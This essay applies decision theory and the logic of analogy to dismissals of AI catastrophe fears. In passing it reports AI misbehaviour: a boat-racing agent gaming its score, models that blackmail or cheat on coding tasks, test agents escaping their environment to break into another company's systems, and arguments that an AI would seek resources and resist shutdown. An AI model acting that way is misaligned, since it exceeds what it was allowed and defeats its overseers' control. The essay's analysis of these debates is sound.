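# The Monster Under the Bed: When Concern About Unlikely Catastrophes Is Rational

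## What does the monster-under-the-bed comparison claim?

Many young children imagine a monster under the bed, and adults use it as a byword for a danger that does not exist. Comparing a worry to this fear implies that the worried person needs comforting, or perhaps teasing, and that nobody needs to take precautions. People make the comparison about politics, new technology and the end of the world. Whether they are right is partly a question about arguments by analogy but mostly one for decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when the outcome is uncertain. The hard cases are dangers that nobody has yet seen and that probably will not come, but would be terrible if they did.

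The comparison is a commonplace with no known inventor. Children in many cultures meet some version of the creature, under names that in Scientific American's *What's the Bogeyman?* include the jumbie, the bhoot, Krampus and Baba Yaga, and the likening of adult dread to a child's fear of the dark goes back at least to Roman poetry. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. A child fears a monster under the bed.
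2. There is no monster, so the fear is groundless.
3. The disputed threat is like the monster.
4. So the fear of the disputed threat is groundless too.

The argument depends on step 3, which is vague because any two things are alike in some respect. A gas leak is invisible, like the monster, but that is no reason to ignore it. To judge the argument, a listener has to know which likeness the speaker has in mind.

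An unusually clear example is Hansen's (2023) *Fear of AI Is Superstitious Mumbo Jumbo*, published on a website for software developers. Hansen compared people who have nightmares about murderous machines to a child afraid of the bogeyman under the bed. He ended by telling Elon Musk and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who have both warned about artificial intelligence, to sleep tight and not let the monster scare them. He argued that machines do not want anything and that people have long attributed human qualities to dolls, pets and tools. He combines these arguments, but either could fail without the other.

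### Jack Clark's reversal

The same image can support the opposite conclusion. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used it in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a talk he gave in Berkeley, California, in October 2025. As a child, he said, he saw shapes in his dark bedroom and thought they were creatures that meant him harm, but when he switched on the light he found clothes on a chair, or a bookshelf, or a lampshade. He said that humanity is now the child, and that the light reveals "true creatures", the powerful and somewhat unpredictable AI systems of today and those to come. Many people want to turn the light off again, he added, and some are spending tremendous sums to persuade the public that the creature is only a pile of clothes on a chair.

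As an argument, the reversal has the same weakness as the original. Hansen assumes an empty room, Clark assumes an occupied one, and a listener who doubts either of them will find nothing in the picture to settle the matter. Clark warned that people who think the creature unreal are guaranteed to lose. That holds only if there is a creature. (His own image wavers a little: the light is on at the start of the talk, and some minutes later he is staring at the pile of clothes in the dark, sure that it is coming to life.)

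Clark's evidence matters more than the image of the monster. He pointed to Anthropic's published report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then its newest model, which showed a jump in signs of situational awareness. The model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He also recalled a program from 2016 that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing video game. The program learned to score by circling through the same high-score barrel forever, hitting walls and catching fire on the way, and it never finished the race. Other people can check claims like these, though the claims fall far short of showing that a catastrophe is coming. Clark also said he could not rule out that future systems will want a say in the design of their successors. That is a much weaker argument, because a child cannot rule out the monster either.

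In one prominent reply to Clark, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" (bending regulation to a company's own advantage) through fear-mongering, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The reply addressed Anthropic's motives rather than whether the danger is real. According to Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the core of the charge is that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial tactic. That may be so, but a company can profit from a warning that is true.

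### Three claims in one image

Someone who compares a threat to a monster under the bed may mean that the threat does not exist. Supporting that claim requires either a thorough search or a reason why the threat is impossible. A parent has both, since checking under the bed takes ten seconds and nothing known to biology could live there. Hansen's remark that machines want nothing is meant to show impossibility, but it does so only if a thing without wants cannot do large-scale harm. Clark's boat is small-scale evidence against that premise, because it repeatedly wrecked itself without any craving that Hansen would recognise. Hansen's own observation that cars have killed millions of people also counts against it. Admitting ignorance does not support the claim either. Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows whether machines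 too capable for humans to control are even possible, which is a much weaker claim than "fairy tale".

He may mean something more modest, that the threat is possible but too unlikely to act on. The writers Annalee Newitz and Charlie Jane Anders made roughly this claim, according to Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go*, when they suggested that a world-destroying AI is about as likely as other science fiction monsters. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has rated the danger as less likely than an asteroid strike, according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*. Supporting such a claim requires at least a rough estimate of the probability and some account of what we would give up by acting. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids, so a danger less likely than an asteroid strike may still justify precautions. Showing that some other danger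 is more likely isn't enough either. A former physicist, writing in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, argues that the most likely danger of AI is not a war on humanity, but also says, without contradiction, that people are right to worry about a superintelligence that might outwit its makers.

Or the speaker may mean that the fear comes from the fearful person and not from the world. LeCun also made this claim when he told the BBC that the idea of an AI takeover is "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported in 2023 in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Kennedy's column on American politics, *The Monster Under the Bed*, cast some frightened adults as the child, and complexity and ambiguity as their monsters. Both exist, so her comparison can only be about how those adults respond to them.

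Here the speaker needs evidence that people would feel the fear whether or not the danger was real. Such evidence may well be available, but it wouldn't show whether the danger is real. A child who cries every night will also cry on the night a burglar climbs in, so his crying isn't evidence either way about whether there is a burglar.

Explaining a fear away works best against someone who has no other grounds for it. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* holds that the real answer to alarmed AI researchers concerns framing, not probabilities, and complains that everyone assumes the people making the technology must know best. This is a serious challenge to a reader who believes in the danger only because insiders do. If culture or self-importance would lead insiders to believe in the danger whether or not it was real, that reader has lost his only reason to believe in it.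 But the challenge doesn't affect arguments that don't rest on the insiders' authority, and those still need an answer.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter says she thinks such stories reveal more about the people who tell them than about language models, but she first checks the facts of one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said on television and in print that GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep robots out. Gefter consults the transcripts of the experiment and calls Harari's version wildly misleading. The transcripts are evidence about what happened, and they would count against his story even if it had never frightened anyone.

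### Belief, worry and action

"Irrational" can describe a belief, a feeling of worry or an action, and a person can be irrational in one of these and rational in the others. A nervous flyer may know that the plane will almost certainly land safely and be right to buy the ticket, but still grip the armrest in fear. A homeowner with fire insurance believes there will be no fire this year and does not worry about one, but still pays the premium. A parent who looks under the bed does not believe in the monster, but looking is sensible because it takes almost no effort and calms the child.

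Belief, action and worry each have their own standard. A belief is reasonable if the evidence supports it. An action is reasonable if its expected benefits justify its downsides. Worry is harder to judge because whether it fits the size of the danger and whether it does any good are separate questions, and their answers may differ.

Several people in the argument over AI have made a similar distinction. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) calls anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation of the preceding ten days absurd and irresponsible. Konik, writing on the forum LessWrong, is willing to consider a danger, plan for it and ask for advice about it, but tries not to worry. LeCun scorns "doomsayers" but, according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair two leading researchers warn*, accepts that nobody should dismiss a risk just because it causes fear. He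 objects to despair because people who think doom is inevitable stop looking for solutions.

Speakers use the monster comparison to address a person's fear, then draw an unjustified conclusion about the person's beliefs or actions. "Calm down" may be excellent advice for a homeowner who lies awake listening for flames, but it doesn't follow that the homeowner should cancel their fire insurance.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

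Decision theorists assign numbers to beliefs and outcomes so they can compare options. A **credence** is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. If someone thinks rain this afternoon is as likely as drawing a red ball at random from a bag of three red balls and seven white ones, their credence in rain is 0.3.

**Bayes' rule** gives the credence a person should have in a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

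P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the credence before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. Suppose a parent hears scratching from a child's bedroom and wonders whether the cat is in there. On 100 typical nights, the cat is in the room on 10 and scratches on 8 of those. On the 90 nights without the cat, pipes and branches make the same noise on 9. The parent therefore hears scratching on 17 nights, and the cat causes it on 8 of them. So the parent's credence that the cat is in the room should rise from 10 percent to 8/17, or about 47 percent.

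Suppose the possible danger is a monster instead of a cat. The parent's credence in the monster starts at 1 in a quadrillion, and the noise is again eight times as likely if the monster is there as if it is not. The new credence is about 8 in a quadrillion, so the parent can go back to bed. If the starting credence were 1 in 100, equally strong evidence would raise it to about 1 in 13. Two people can hear the same noise, both reason correctly, and still end up with very different credences because their starting credences were very different. Much of the disagreement about speculative dangers has this form.

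**Utility** is a number used in decisions to measure how good or bad an outcome is. It need not be proportional to money. Losing 1,000 dollars might count as −1 for a rich person and −50 for someone who then cannot pay the rent.

The **expected utility** of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the afternoon with a 0.3 chance of rain, suppose a soaking has a utility of −10, carrying an umbrella −1, and staying dry with free hands 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3. Taking it has an expected utility of −1, since the outcome is worth −1 whether or not it rains. So the person should take the umbrella even though they correctly believe that it probably won't rain. The fact that rain is unlikely is not, by itself, a reason to leave the umbrella behind.

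### Low and tiny probabilities

"Unlikely" covers a huge range of probabilities, and treating them all alike causes much confusion. Runs of heads with a fair coin illustrate how much these probabilities differ.

| Chance | Heads in a row (approximately) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | low |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | low |
| 1 in a million | 20 | bottom of the low range |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | between low and tiny |
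| 1 in a trillion | 40 | tiny |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 50 | tiny |

A **low** probability is one that people ordinarily act on, roughly from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million. A **tiny** probability is far below any that people ordinarily act on. The border between them is blurred, but the difference can be enormous. If all 8 billion people alive tossed a coin 20 times, about 7,600 of them would get all heads. If they each tossed a coin 50 times every day, it would take about 385 years, on average, for one person to get all heads in a day's tosses.

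The gap matters for expected utility. A 1-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million units has an expected utility of −10. A 1-in-a-quadrillion chance has the same expected utility only if the loss is a billion times larger, and few ordinary misfortunes could be that large.

The figures that worried people give for an AI catastrophe are well above the lowest probabilities in the table. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, cited by New Humanist, the median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, assuming someone builds a superintelligence. Hinton has said 10 percent within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Prospect. These numbers describe different events over different periods, and all of them may be far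 too high. But a critic who compares Hubinger's concern to fear of a monster under the bed is disputing his estimate, and should give a reason to think the right number is many thousands of times smaller.

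## When does a comparison with an imaginary danger justify dismissing a real question?

Adults are right to dismiss the monster under the bed, so someone who compares another danger to it offers a reason to dismiss that danger too. The strength of that reason depends on what the two dangers have in common. Philosophers have long studied which shared features matter and have found that many are irrelevant.

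An argument by analogy compares a familiar case, the **source**, with the case in dispute, the **target**. Because the two are alike in some known ways, the arguer concludes that the target probably shares a further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a successful example. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann gave mice a synthetic compound that was chemically similar to morphine. Their tails curled into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might share morphine's other effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was a good painkiller. A weaker example is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that there may be life on other planets. Reid noted that, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

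### Likeness and cause

Why is Schaumann's argument so much better than Reid's? In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse suggested writing the source and the target in two columns. She called the likenesses and differences between the columns horizontal relations. The connections within a column, such as whether having a moon has anything to do with supporting life, she called vertical relations. The monster comparison looks like this in her layout:

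| The monster (source) | The disputed threat (target) |
|---|---|
| Nobody has seen it | Nobody has seen it |
| It frightens people | It frightens people |
| Something like it appears in stories | Something like it appears in stories |
| The fear of it is groundless | So the fear of it is groundless? |

The entries in each row match perfectly, but in the first column, the top three entries don't make the bottom one true. Wolves, for example, also frighten children and appear in fairy tales, but they do bite.

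Hesse thought that a good analogy in science must meet three requirements. The two cases must share observable properties, the vertical relations (those between properties within a case) must be causal, and nobody must have shown that the target lacks something essential to how the source works. For example, scientists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. The model was very useful until they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, which made the analogy unacceptable under Hesse's third requirement.

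The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her requirements as a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and sulphur smell. Pointed metal attracts electricity in the laboratory, so he predicted in 1749 that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction, but the argument was still good. He used it as a reason to run an experiment, which he called for in his next sentence. People often use analogies this way, to argue that an idea deserves a closer look. Someone who mentions the monster under the bed is usually arguing that an idea doesn't deserve a closer look, which takes stronger support.

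To judge an analogy, we need to understand how each similarity affects the conclusion, because an extra similarity can weaken the argument. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life exists on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it is more like Antarctica now than it was then. But cold makes life harder, so this added similarity makes life less likely on Mars today than on ancient Mars.

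Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, therefore starts with the vertical relations. The arguer must first say exactly what connects the known features of the source to the conclusion. He must then check that the same connection could hold in the target, and in particular that the target isn't known to lack any feature on which the connection depends. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which might suggest that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To test this analogy, Bartha would list the assumptions used in the proof about rectangles and see whether any of them fails in three dimensions, rather than count the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

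For the monster, this means asking why adults are entitled to dismiss it, and then whether those reasons also apply to the disputed threat.

### Answering one comparison with another

A listener can also reply with a comparison of her own. The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier calls this method refutation by logical analogy in her textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*. The listener builds a second argument with the same structure as the first, but with true premises and a conclusion that everybody knows is false. For example, in 1546 the physician Girolamo Fracastoro proposed that tiny, invisible seeds carry disease from one person to another. A neighbour could have dismissed the seeds as being like goblins, because nobody had seen one, they were frightening, and they sounded like something from a story, but infections were still killing people.

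The parallel shows that a danger can be unseen, frightening and story-like and still be real. It doesn't show that any other unseen danger exists, and whoever made the original comparison can repair it by naming a better similarity.

Govier also distinguishes analogies that predict from analogies that appeal to consistency. Schaumann was making a prediction, so he needed real mice and real morphine. An appeal to consistency can use an invented case, because its point is that people should treat like cases alike. The monster comparison is mostly an appeal to consistency: "You don't lose sleep over monsters, so why lose sleep over this?" To answer it, the worried person only has to name a relevant difference between monsters and the danger in question.

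### What makes the monster dismissible

Adults have at least four reasons for dismissing the monster:

1. Nothing consistent with known biology could be living there.
2. People have looked many times, in a way that would have found it.
3. The child's fear has a full explanation that doesn't involve a monster.
4. People who know more than the child disagree with him.

Biology gives a very strong reason to dismiss the monster under the bed. An animal big enough to hurt a child has to eat, breathe, get in and out of the room, and have parents of its own. A species that lived unnoticed in bedrooms would contradict much of what zoologists know about large animals. Contradicting existing knowledge is different from lacking an explanation of how something could work. For decades, many geologists wrongly rejected continental drift, partly because nobody could name a force strong enough to move a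 continent.

Looking and finding nothing is a good reason to dismiss a danger only if looking would have revealed it. Shining a torch under the bed would reveal a large animal but not carbon monoxide.

An explanation of the fear justifies dismissing the danger only if it accounts for all the evidence. A bedtime story, a dark room and a coat on a chair account for everything the child reports. If he also had bite marks on his ankle, those things would not explain the marks, and his parents would want to know what caused them.

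The adults' disagreement with the child matters because they know more about houses and animals, and because they all agree with each other. Someone might suspect one tired father of saying whatever will get his son to sleep, but nobody can suspect every zoologist of doing that. If half of zoologists thought there might be something under the bed, most parents would let the child sleep elsewhere.

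These reasons support one another, and a danger that lacks one of them may still be safe to ignore. A factory could poison a town's water, for example, but good water tests can justify dismissing a rumour that it has. The tests are then the reason to dismiss the rumour, and comparing it to a monster under the bed adds nothing.

### One look under the bed

How much should one look under the bed change a parent's mind? Suppose the parent generously puts the chance of a monster at 1 in 1,000 before looking. If there is a monster, a parent who looks with a torch will see it 95 percent of the time. If there isn't, the parent will always see an empty floor.

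Imagine a million bedrooms that fit this description. A thousand of them have monsters, of which parents find 950 and miss 50. The other 999,000 rooms have no monster and look empty. That makes 999,050 rooms in which the floor looks empty, and 50 of them contain a monster. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(monster | empty floor) = (0.05 × 0.001) / (0.05 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.999) ≈ 0.00005

An empty floor is twenty times more probable without a monster than with one, so seeing an empty floor under the bed should lower the parent's estimated probability of a monster from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

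A careless look provides much less evidence. If a glance from the doorway would find a monster only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the credence from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,100. A parent who reports finding nothing should also say how likely he was to find a monster if one was there.

Further looks help if they are independent, meaning that a monster that escaped one look is no more likely than any other to escape the next. A second careful look then lowers the credence to about 1 in 400,000, and a third to about 1 in 8 million. But if the torch misses one monster in twenty because one in twenty is invisible, the first look still lowers the credence to about 1 in 20,000, and more looks don't lower it any further.

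### The monster that nobody could find

The astronomer Carl Sagan described a creature of this sort in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor sees no dragon, and Sagan explains that it is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but this dragon floats in the air. An infrared sensor won't detect its fire, which gives off no heat, and spray paint won't stick because the dragon has no body. Sagan then asks how this dragon differs from no dragon at all.

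An empty garage is exactly as probable with Sagan's dragon as without it, so looking inside doesn't change the credence that the dragon exists. The claim is **unfalsifiable**, which means that no possible observation would count against it, and no observation can support it either.

A child who says, after the search, that the monster must be invisible does not make it any more likely to exist. The parent's original credence of 1 in 1,000 covered every kind of monster. If one monster in twenty is invisible, the credence in an invisible monster was only 1 in 20,000 before the search. It is about the same afterwards, because the search ruled out visible monsters but could not detect invisible ones. If the child adds that the monster is also silent and weightless, he makes it less probable still, because fewer of the possible monsters fit the description.

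A dragon that can't affect anything can't do any harm. A real danger must have some effect, and once it does, somebody could detect it. The difficult cases are dangers that might give no sign until it is too late to prevent harm.

Suppose an engineer says a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, and only cars have ever crossed it. Thousands of safe car crossings are very little evidence about whether she is right. Her claim is falsifiable, but the obvious test could kill the driver. She can still get evidence in other ways, such as bending samples of the same steel or checking whether her formula correctly predicts which other bridges have failed. Her warning then deserves as much trust as the theory behind it. If she had no samples and no formula, and found a new excuse every time something heavier than a car got across, her claim would be much like that of the man with the dragon.

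### Where a fear comes from

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of how somebody came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake with its tail in its mouth. Daydreams are a poor source of chemical knowledge, but chemists later confirmed by experiment that benzene is a ring.

The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is the only evidence. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A man who discovers that somebody has slipped him the pill should stop trusting his belief until he has looked it up, because the pill would have given him the belief whatever happened in 1815. But the discovery is no evidence that Napoleon won, and he did in fact lose.

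An argument of this kind, which philosophers call a **debunking explanation**, removes a piece of evidence. The person's credence should return to what it would have been without that evidence, which may be well above zero. For the monster it is very near zero, because of what we know from biology and from looking under the bed with a torch. Explaining a child's fear therefore seems to settle the question completely, and it's easy to forget that this other evidence was needed.

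Someone who explains away another person's fear should also look for a similar explanation of their own calm. People may disbelieve in a danger because they want a quiet life or because their salary depends on ignoring it.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, draw a related distinction between two kinds of cause for increased worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence, such as a scientific report that climate change is doing damage faster than expected. An extrinsic cause supplies no evidence, as when a film with attractive actors makes its audience anxious about the climate. Agar and Vilaça add that if the audience had been worrying too little, the film may bring them closer to the right amount of worry, though only by luck.

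### The dispute over AI catastrophe

The argument over whether AI could wipe out humanity is a good test of the comparison. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the danger seriously, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport and repeating that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander replied with a letter, and Pinker answered in November with a very long essay. They disagree about less than their tone suggests. According to Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

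Newport and Pinker both question whether there is a mechanism for the danger. Newport argues that superintelligence is many key innovations away and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He thinks AI companies hide this gap by assuming that their models will program better versions of themselves. Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He has also ridiculed the idea that a clever tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase that a commenter quotes under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*.

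Alexander answers with a parallel argument. A joke paper from 2017 argued that machines can never be larger than people because size, like intelligence, isn't a single quantity: a snake may be very long but only a few inches tall. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He adds that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome their elementary mistakes, and they did. (Pinker now admits that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report.) The usual reply about domination is that a machine wouldn't need to crave it, because having more resources and nobody able to switch it off would help it achieve whatever goal it had.

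The cruise ship example shows that "smarter than humans" has a meaning, but not that a smarter machine would turn against people. The point about resources concerns what would be useful to a machine, and real machines may not act that way. Still, Agar and Vilaça, who suspect that people worry too much about superintelligence, concede that it breaks no known law of logic or physics. Newport has identified a gap in engineering, which is a much weaker objection than the biological one against the monster.

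Pinker makes a better argument in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he complains that the worriers build long chains of reasoning out of "one dubious assumption after another". If a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is only 1 in 64. Adding vivid detail to a scenario also makes it less probable. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030. A story that specific is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. But other routes to disaster may exist, and 1 in 64 is far higher than any sensible estimate of the chance that there is a monster under the bed.

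Whether such a comparison justifies dismissal depends partly on whether anybody has looked for the danger. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the best-known book on the danger of AI killing everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their systems to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues say that, by that logic, a coworker who brings in homemade cookies may be planning to poison the office. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about current systems, and don't demand to see a murderous superintelligence.

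That demand is fair, and the engineer with the bridge has to meet it too. The cookies are a less convincing parallel, because office workers have long experience of coworkers and nobody has any experience of machines more capable than people. One commenter on the essay argues that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. If so, watching today's systems isn't enough to rule it out. But today's events can't support a theory that predicts nothing unusual today. Yudkowsky and Soares cite current misbehaviour, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as a sign of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues consider the same behaviour all too human. These examples can't show which theory is right unless one predicts something that the other rules out.

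In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, a veteran AI entrepreneur, blames a badly designed test, and Newport calls it negligence. Even if they are right, the incident shows that AI can do serious damage that nobody asked for. It does not show that AI would try to exterminate humanity or could succeed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers and found many bold but unsupported claims, conclude that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. This is a problem for the worriers, but it also means that sceptics can't claim to have checked and found no danger, as a parent can after looking for a monster under the bed.

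The comparison is most useful for explaining the fear. Kaplan calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because of science fiction. Agar and Vilaça call it a "charismatic" threat, one that attracts attention the way a Siberian tiger does and an endangered mole-rat doesn't. They think people worry more partly because ChatGPT's abilities gave them some reason to, and partly because of the *Terminator* films. However, they don't estimate how likely the danger is, so they can't say how much of the worry is excessive. A danger that appears in fiction can also turn out to be real, as atomic bombs did after H. G. Wells put them in a novel in 1914.

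The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* mixes the genetic fallacy with a proper argument. Its author can't forget that Yudkowsky and Soares come from the "community of nerds" that produced Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it. Their background is not an objection to their book. He then argues that their case works only if machines become conscious and really want things. This claim is about machines, and it would matter if it were true.

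Finally, only some of the better-informed people disagree with the frightened ones. Prospect reports that Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". The linguist Emily Bender objects in Prospect that the news media ignore expertise from outside the industry. She may be right, and a wider panel might well be more sceptical, but it would still be divided. Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker, quoted by Robbins, dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". If the figures are only moods, we can't use them to judge the size of the danger, or to conclude that it is small.

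## How much do past false alarms and a lack of evidence prove?

We can't inspect the future, but we can look up how earlier warnings turned out. In 2026 a columnist at TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology website, did this for fears of new technology. Newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might soon take control. In 1986 the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler imagined tiny self-copying machines consuming all life on Earth, a scenario known as "grey goo", and by 2004 he wished he had never coined the term. In 1992 an English professor made a joke about "Frankenfood", and a decade of alarm about genetically modified crops followed. The columnist predicts that in 30 years somebody will be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s, but admits that this time the loudest alarms come from the people who build the technology.

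The argument from past false alarms can be much stronger than a list of failed predictions. *On AI Doom*, an essay from 2026, grants that if every generation had a well-reasoned case for the end of the world, it would be rational to largely disregard the latest one, even if it sounded reasonable. This follows from Bayes' rule. If people make convincing cases for doom whether or not it is coming, a convincing case is weak evidence and should move the listener little from the starting probability. The record of failures makes that starting probability low. If 1 in 500 such warnings had come true, a new one would start at 0.2 percent. Specific evidence about the new threat could still raise that figure, and people do act on chances of 0.2 percent.

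### Failed warnings and fair samples

Most people who argue from past false alarms don't count any cases. In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticized an online argument that people once feared coffee, that coffee proved safe, and that AI will therefore be safe too. Alexander compared this to hearing about someone who wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish, and concluding that AI is a kind of fish.

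Everybody already knows that some warnings fail, so the value of another example depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose one person thinks 99 percent of warnings fail and another thinks half do. If they draw five past warnings at random and all five failed, the result strongly supports the first view, because it had a 95 percent chance on that view and only a 3 percent chance on the other. But a columnist who goes looking for failures will find five whichever view is right, so his examples don't support either one over the other.

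Someone could also collect examples of dangers that people worried about too little until many had died. Alexander lists tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and al-Qaeda. He argues that anyone who uses past panics as a guide would have to show that panics are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so or could. This seems a little too pessimistic, since a researcher could at least collect every warning in one newspaper over one decade and see what happened, though a few anecdotes wouldn't be enough.

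Alexander noticed the same flaw in an argument on his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells people who are sure that superintelligence is impossible how the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. The story shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but that refutes only someone who claims to be absolutely certain. People have also been right to call things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

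Even coffee is a doubtful example of a false alarm. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that people who met in them did help bring about the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

*On AI Doom* looks for past fears of human extinction that experts took seriously. Physicists briefly worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, until they did the calculation. Biologists paused some gene-splicing research in 1974 and resumed it under containment rules a year later, but few of them had feared extinction. Experts never shared the public's fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Climate scientists expect serious harm but not extinction. In the essay's view, only nuclear war has caused a lasting fear among experts like their present fear of AI,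 and the world came close to nuclear war more than once.

The essay leaves out overpopulation. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies risks from AI, writes in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s thought it threatened human survival, and that it turned out not to be a major risk. Experts have therefore feared extinction a little more often than the essay suggests, but there are still too few cases to estimate reliably how often such fears prove wrong.

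### Disasters that people prevented

Some predicted disasters may not have happened because people heeded the warnings. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900 and break down, a problem known as Y2K. According to *On AI Doom*, organisations spent an estimated 300 to 600 billion dollars on repairs, and many systems would otherwise have failed. Little went wrong when the new year came, and much of the public decided that the problem had been a hoax.

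We would expect a quiet New Year's Day in 2000 whether the Y2K bug was harmless or programmers had fixed it. To tell which, we need to know what happened to people who made no repairs. One reader of Astral Codex Ten remembers expecting considerable damage because about half of small businesses, roughly a quarter of the economy, had done nothing. Very little went wrong, and he still doesn't know why. Another reader suggests that repairs protected these firms too, because they used standard software that the companies selling it had already fixed. If that's wrong, much of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted. These are recollections and guesses from a comment section, so they can't settle the matter.

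The same reasoning applies to anyone who takes credit for a disaster that never came. A parent may spray "monster repellent" around the bedroom every night and never see a monster, but that doesn't show that the spray works. Showing that a precaution worked requires evidence that the danger was real, such as a computer that failed when an engineer set its clock forward to 2000.

Cautious people can also build up a bad record by warning early. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor whose patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. She tells him not to, because nobody knows if it is safe, but he takes it and is fine. Suppose he then keeps doubling the dose, and she repeats her warning each time. By the time he reaches a dangerous dose, the earlier safe ones have given him reason to ignore her. But a safe 100 mg is only weak evidence about 800 mg. She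 also said only that she couldn't rule out harm, not that he would fall ill, so his good health doesn't show that she was wrong. He would have better reason to ignore her if she had called the first dose deadly, or if she gave the same warning about every drug.

### Which past cases should we count?

Even someone who collected a complete and fair record would have to choose a **reference class**, the set of past cases whose frequency they use to estimate the chance of a new one. The same threat belongs to many classes, and these can give very different estimates. Philosophers call this the **reference class problem**.

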